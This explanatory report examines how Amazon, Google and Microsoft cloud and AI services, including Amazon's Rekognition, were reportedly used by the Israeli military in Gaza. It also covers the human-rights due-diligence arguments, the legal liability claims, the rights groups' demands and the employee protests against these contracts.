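The Guardian's report of 16 November 2026 described an Amazon product that analyses data as well as storing it. Davies and Abraham drew on leaked documents and interviews with military sources. A military department called Rolling Stone keeps a large database of photographs of Palestinians. In early 2024, it uploaded 3.5 million of the photographs to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post, the department told Amazon that it wanted to use Rekognition, the company's image analysis service, for a face recognition project.

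That notice matters more to Amazon's responsibility than the number of photographs. Amazon replied that it cannot see what customers run, but a company doesn't need to inspect a customer's files if the customer has told it the purpose. Amazon also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying that customers come there for routine meetings. The military said it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

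According to Hürriyet Daily News' summary of the report, soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, and the technology compared the pictures with military databases to identify people and flag suspected militants. The Jerusalem Post adds that the military reportedly used Rekognition to look for Israeli hostages. But BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short item based on the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, says nobody knows whether the system ever became operational. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* says the documents do not establish that Rekognition decided any particular arrest, or show what accuracy threshold and human checks the military applied.

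These gaps partly support a complaint from HonestReporting, a group that monitors coverage of Israel. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, objected that the newspaper never told readers what the tool can and can't do. The tool's abilities would matter a great deal to anyone it wrongly matched with a militant, but they are irrelevant to whether the military uploaded the photographs or told Amazon why.

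For Google, the closest parallel is the officers' reported use of Google Photos to pick out faces in Gaza. Akram-Boshar (2026) notes in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* that The New York Times described the wider face recognition programme as an "experimental effort" that sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. This is evidence that soldiers used a Google product to analyse images of Palestinians, with reported harm to people they detained. It is weak evidence of Google's complicity, because Google Photos is a consumer service that an officer can use without Project Nimbus or any help from the company.

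### Storage, analysis and targeting

Witnesses have described military intelligence archives on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, but there is no report of one on Google's in these investigations. Sources told +972 that the military bought more from Google Cloud during the war, mostly through Nimbus. The evidence that the military used a company's services for analysis is strongest for Microsoft, because the intelligence officer's account is consistent with both the purchase records and the AI use that Covington found. For Amazon, the evidence is mainly the Rekognition project.

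No published evidence shows that any of the three companies ran a targeting system. Dembinsky said the applications for marking targets, watching drone footage and controlling fire ran on the military's internal cloud, which she called a "weapons platform". Early in the war, an intelligence system used for many of the attacks crashed because so many users logged in, and the army considered moving it to a public cloud. The source who described this dilemma did not say that the army moved it. Anatoly Kushnir, whose company Comm-IT helps military units move to the cloud, said that some intelligence was there but "the operational side is definitely not". +972 could not confirm that civilian companies had helped to develop Lavender.

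However, Colonel Assaf Navot, a former army technology official who also works for Comm-IT, said the military can bring the "brain" of the cloud companies, such as their AI services, into its closed networks. About a third of the purchases in the leaked Microsoft records were for systems isolated from the internet, which makes intelligence or combat use more likely. One of the customers was Ofek, the air force unit that manages the list of potential bombing targets, but the records don't show what it used Azure for.

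Fatafta's claim that the targeting systems depend on the companies' infrastructure is therefore most plausible for Microsoft, whose tools processed intelligence that officers compared with the systems' output. The evidence shows that Azure supplied useful information, but it doesn't show that Lavender or The Gospel would have stopped working without it. According to The Decoder, Palantir, which Fatafta also names, says the Israeli systems don't depend on its technology and existed before its 2024 partnership with the defence ministry.

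## What Fatafta and the protesting workers demand, and how the companies answered

Fatafta judges the companies by the UN Guiding Principles, under which a serious risk is reason enough to act, so she doesn't think a company can wait for proof that its cloud ran a targeting system. Most of the rights groups' letters to Google, Amazon and Microsoft rely on the same standard. The protesting workers simply want the contracts to end.

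### What the Guiding Principles ask of a company in a war

Under the principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in the harm. If it contributes to an abuse, it should stop and help to repair the damage. If a customer uses its product to commit an abuse to which the company has not contributed, the company should use its influence over the customer to reduce the harm. Fatafta and her allies treat the cloud providers as contributors, which is why they ask for reparations as well as an end to sales. None of the companies has accepted that description.

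Access Now's *Microsoft must come clean on its role in Israel’s war on Gaza*, a September 2025 letter from six rights groups, draws on a UN Development Programme guide to explain the heightened due diligence companies need in wartime. A company should study the conflict and how its business affects it, then act on what it finds. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a "legal compliance issue", taking as much care as if a court could convict it. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) argues that Microsoft had ample reason to carry out these checks long before the call archive became public, given the length of the occupation and years of UN and press reports.

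The process starts with finding out whom the business may harm, with help from independent experts and the people affected. Google did part of this in its assessment before the Nimbus deal. In *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus* (2024), a letter to Google's head of human rights, EFF director Cindy Cohn asked whether the company had also consulted Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The process has to continue after the sale, which is hard when the contract lets the supplier see so little. Cohn asked whether secrecy rules kept the company from even knowing which agencies had access.

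The company should then act on its findings. Google's consultants advised it to withhold AI tools from the military, but it didn't. Once a contract is in force, a supplier has most influence when it can threaten to cut off service, which the Nimbus contract reportedly rules out. Microsoft kept more freedom. For several weeks after 7 October 2023, it gave Israel emergency help to rescue hostages, and it says it approved some requests and refused others.

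The company should then check whether its measures work. This is difficult but possible for a supplier that can't see how the customer uses the product. Microsoft's investigators learned a good deal from the company's own business records, and as far as the published terms show, Google and Amazon could search theirs in the same way.

The process also includes public reporting. Under the principles, a company may keep commercial secrets but should disclose enough for outsiders to judge how it responded. The terms of Nimbus are secret, and neither Google nor Amazon has published an assessment of the project.

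If a company can't reduce the harm, it should consider leaving and weigh the damage its departure would do. Nimbus also serves health and education ministries, so an abrupt exit could hurt people who have nothing to do with the war. That favors a gradual or partial withdrawal, but the reported ban on suspension would make even a partial one a breach of contract. Google and Amazon can't easily use the ban as an excuse, because they agreed to it when they should have secured a way out.

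### The case for aiding and abetting

The rights groups also warn the companies about legal liability. In *Obligations of Third States and Corporations to Prevent and Punish Genocide*, an opinion commissioned by Al-Haq and SOMO, Pietropaoli (2024) writes that liability requires deliberate help, knowledge of its likely effects, and a "substantial effect" on the crime. A court would not first have to find Israel responsible. Pietropaoli argues that the International Court of Justice's order of January 2024 made governments aware of the risk of genocide. Access Now says that technology companies, too, "should be on notice".

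Fatafta's main precedent is the case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it turned into mustard gas and used against Kurds. In 2007, a Dutch appeals court sentenced him to 17 years for aiding war crimes, because he knew what the chemicals could be used for. But he was acquitted of complicity in genocide, because prosecutors could not show he knew the regime intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. On this precedent, a case against a cloud provider would be easier to make for war crimes than for genocide, the word Fatafta uses most.

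Proving a substantial effect may be even harder. Pietropaoli includes technology in a list of military supplies that she calls essential to Israel's operations. She is more cautious about Nimbus itself, writing only that its services "risk being used" in those operations. Access Now's summary of the opinion is somewhat less cautious.

As Fatafta concedes, the International Criminal Court can't try companies, so only executives could face charges there. But the court's statute covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. On a strict reading, this requires more than the knowledge test in the opinion, and an executive who sold cloud services for profit might not meet the stricter standard. Some national courts can try companies, so they are a more realistic route.

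So far the lawyers have mainly sent warnings. In December 2025 a coalition of legal groups told Microsoft that its services exposed it to liability for "aiding and abetting" atrocity crimes, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*. Microsoft did not respond when the centre invited it to. A second warning followed on 7 December 2026, the evening before the company's annual meeting. In Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups call for an independent investigation of all Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli government. Such a warning can matter in court because it makes it harder for executives to say later that they didn't know.

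### What the rights groups asked for

The groups' demands overlap, but they differ in how much evidence a company should have before it withdraws.

| Who asked, and when | Addressed to | Main demands | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF, September 2024 | Google | Explain what checks it made, who uses Nimbus and what it has done about reported abuses | Google repeatedly promised answers but had given none by 2026 |
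| Access Now, October 2024 | Technology companies, their investors and home states | Stop selling surveillance and dual-use technology; suspend business that supports the occupation; carry out heightened due diligence; plan a responsible exit | Google had already ignored a letter of May 2024 |
| Access Now and five other groups, September 2025 | Microsoft | Publish the review in full; suspend business that contributes to abuses; compensate Palestinians | Microsoft promised a reply by the end of October but had not sent one by May 2026 |
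| Access Now and four other groups, May 2026 | Microsoft | The same, and remove Microsoft's tools and knowledge from the military's reach | Microsoft published a general summary in June 2026 |
| EFF, 2026 | Google and Amazon | Publish an independent assessment of Nimbus; suspend services where there is a credible risk of serious harm | Amazon had ignored EFF's earlier letters |

EFF's demands are the easiest for a company to accept because they leave open whether Nimbus could continue with proper safeguards. EFF's lawyers admit that there isn't conclusive public evidence of misuse for every company, but they call waiting for such proof "willful blindness". Access Now goes further and wants sales of surveillance technology to stop.

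The September 2025 letter to Microsoft is less clear on this point. In one passage the groups ask the company to suspend business where there is evidence that it contributes to abuses. In another they urge it to consider ending all supplies that support Israel's "surveillance, policing, security or military activities". Those supplies could include the cybersecurity work that Smith had just told employees would continue.

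Microsoft's June 2026 summary is the closest it has come to answering the groups' questions. In it, Microsoft describes its human rights programme at length and explains that it chose Covington for its experience with such investigations. The groups had also asked whether Microsoft would carry out a human rights review and how it would compensate Palestinians. Microsoft says outside human rights experts usually conduct its formal impact assessments, but lawyers directed both of these reviews. The summary does not mention compensation.

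Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has defended Nimbus in more general terms. According to KQED, he told Bloomberg in late 2023 that Google was a partner to "like-minded governments that share democratic values" and did not see its work "in a geopolitical context". These remarks explain why Google wanted the contract, but not what it has done to prevent abuses.

### Fatafta's turn to governments and courts

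In her October 2025 brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta writes that technology companies frequently ignore the voluntary Guiding Principles, and she directs her recommendations to governments, regulators and campaigners. She wants governments to make companies disclose financial and research links to Israel's military technology sector, and to impose sanctions on those complicit in atrocities. She also wants investors to sell their shares. By her figures, about 80% of venture capital in Israeli technology comes from abroad, so foreign investors have real influence.

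She also wants lawyers to use the International Court of Justice's 2024 opinion on the occupation. The court said that states must not help maintain it, and Fatafta argues that this opens the way to lawsuits against companies based in those states. Her reading is hopeful, because the opinion is advisory and addresses states, so a claimant would still need a national law that applies to the company. Fatafta expects little from the US government, which she says has made the industry "effectively untouchable". It also imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, after Albanese reported on corporate complicity.

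Her most practical proposal is an alliance between lawyers and technology workers, who can expose secret contracts and help gather evidence. She also still writes to companies, and took part in Access Now's renewed appeal to Microsoft in May 2026.

### No Tech for Apartheid

The workers' campaign began more than two years before Fatafta took up the cloud contracts. On 12 October 2021, The Guardian published an open letter from Google and Amazon employees calling for the cancellation of Nimbus. Common Dreams (2021) reported that the employees wrote that the contract would allow "further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians" and help expand Israeli settlements. More than 40 organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid the next day. Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021) reported over 500 signatories and described Nimbus as a contract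 with the Israeli military, although most of the ministries it serves are civilian.

Ariel Koren, who had led opposition to the contract inside Google, resigned in August 2022. She accused the company of retaliating against her and of silencing Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and anti-Zionist Jewish staff, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Hundreds of employees had signed a petition supporting her. The following month, workers protested in several American cities, and organisers told Tech Brew (2022) that their petition to the two companies had nearly 1,500 signatures. Public support grew quickly after the war began, and by December 2023 nearly 75,000 people had sent the companies a letter demanding that they cancel the contract immediately, according to Left Foot Forward's *Tech workers launch UK campaign and mass call to action* (2023).

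Google replied that the organisers "largely don't work at Google". KQED's reporter found that most people at a San Francisco protest that month did not, though a few were employees. Members told TIME in 2024 that about 40 Google employees were closely involved and that hundreds more sympathised (*Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*). One of them, the engineer Eddie Hatfield, had interrupted a speech by a Google executive and lost his job three days later.

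On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. The company dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more the following week, which is why early accounts give 28 dismissals and Access Now's October 2024 article gives 50.

Google said the protesters had disrupted its offices and obstructed colleagues, and it dismissed claims to the contrary as "just nonsense", Fortune (2024) reported. Pichai told staff that week Google was a business and not a place to debate politics. No Tech for Apartheid called the firings illegal and said it had "yet to hear from a single executive" in three years of protest. A company can reasonably object to employees occupying an office, but that doesn't answer the objection to Nimbus, which other employees had raised through petitions.

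From the 2021 letter to the sit-ins, the campaign's central demand has been to cancel the contract. Rights groups demand better due diligence, which could end with Google keeping the contract under stricter conditions, but the campaign regards any business with what it calls Israeli apartheid as wrong. Albanese thinks the two demands lead to the same result. She argued in a June 2025 report that the companies would have withdrawn "long ago" if they had done proper checks, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admonished for role in facilitating Gaza genocide*.

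### No Azure for Apartheid and the DeepMind resignations

Microsoft's workers made broader demands. No Azure for Apartheid wants the company to audit and disclose its ties to the Israeli government and military, and to end its military contracts. In Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel’s Access to Cloud Services* (2025), Hossam Nasr, one of the organisers, said more than 2,100 employees had signed a petition for a complete break with the military. Microsoft had dismissed Nasr, a software engineer, in October 2024 after he organised a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters.

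In August 2025, protesters set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and a week later occupied Smith's office. Police arrested Nasr at both protests. Others took kayaks to the waterfront homes of Microsoft executives, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Microsoft fired several more employees that month, saying they had seriously breached its policies and that the protests had created safety concerns. Nasr called the cut-off in September a partial win.

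Opposition at Google reached DeepMind, its AI research laboratory. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting in 2025, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about it on internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". In April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", Liguori decided to leave. She resigned on 20 October. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026), citing the BBC, reported that several colleagues had also resigned over military AI and that others were leaving.

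Liguori spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. This is the clearest concession that Google's workers have won in the dispute, but it concerns their freedom to speak and does not change Nimbus. Liguori had worked on electricity networks, so her account is better evidence of how Google handles dissent than of how the Israeli military uses the company's cloud.

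### What moved Microsoft

Nasr told Democracy Now! that there was "no doubt" the cut-off and both of Microsoft's reviews were a direct result of the campaign. Smith instead thanked The Guardian for its reporting. Both had reasons for their accounts, since Nasr wanted to encourage other workers and Smith probably did not want to reward people who had occupied his office.

Judging by the dates, the Guardian's report was probably the immediate trigger. Workers had protested for more than a year without getting a cut-off. The Guardian published its report on 6 August 2025, and Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August, before the camp in Redmond began. The camp and the sit-in therefore can't explain why the review started, though they may have made it harder for Microsoft to prolong it. The six groups' letter came a day after the cut-off, so it can't have contributed to that decision.

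But the influence of staff is hard to separate from that of the press, because the reporters' sources included people at Microsoft. Employees also helped bring about the first review, which Microsoft (2025) said it undertook after they and the public raised concerns about media reports. EFF's *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) attributes the later departure of Microsoft's Israel chief to pressure from the press, civil society and people inside the company.

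Google's workers had protested for longer than Microsoft's, but Google has not announced a cut-off. The most likely reasons for the difference are that journalists had documented a specific archive on Microsoft's servers and that Microsoft's contract allowed it to cut off services.

Some investors concluded that Microsoft's own checks had failed. IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group in Seattle, published a shareholder proposal emphasizing that The Guardian, rather than Microsoft's due diligence, had found the misuse. Another investor document, on Microsoft's investor site, says the law firm Foley Hoag advised the company in 2023 to assess its military contracts, and that Microsoft has never publicly confirmed doing so. Shareholders had already rejected a proposal in December 2025 to examine the company's due diligence, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights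 governance after review* (2026).
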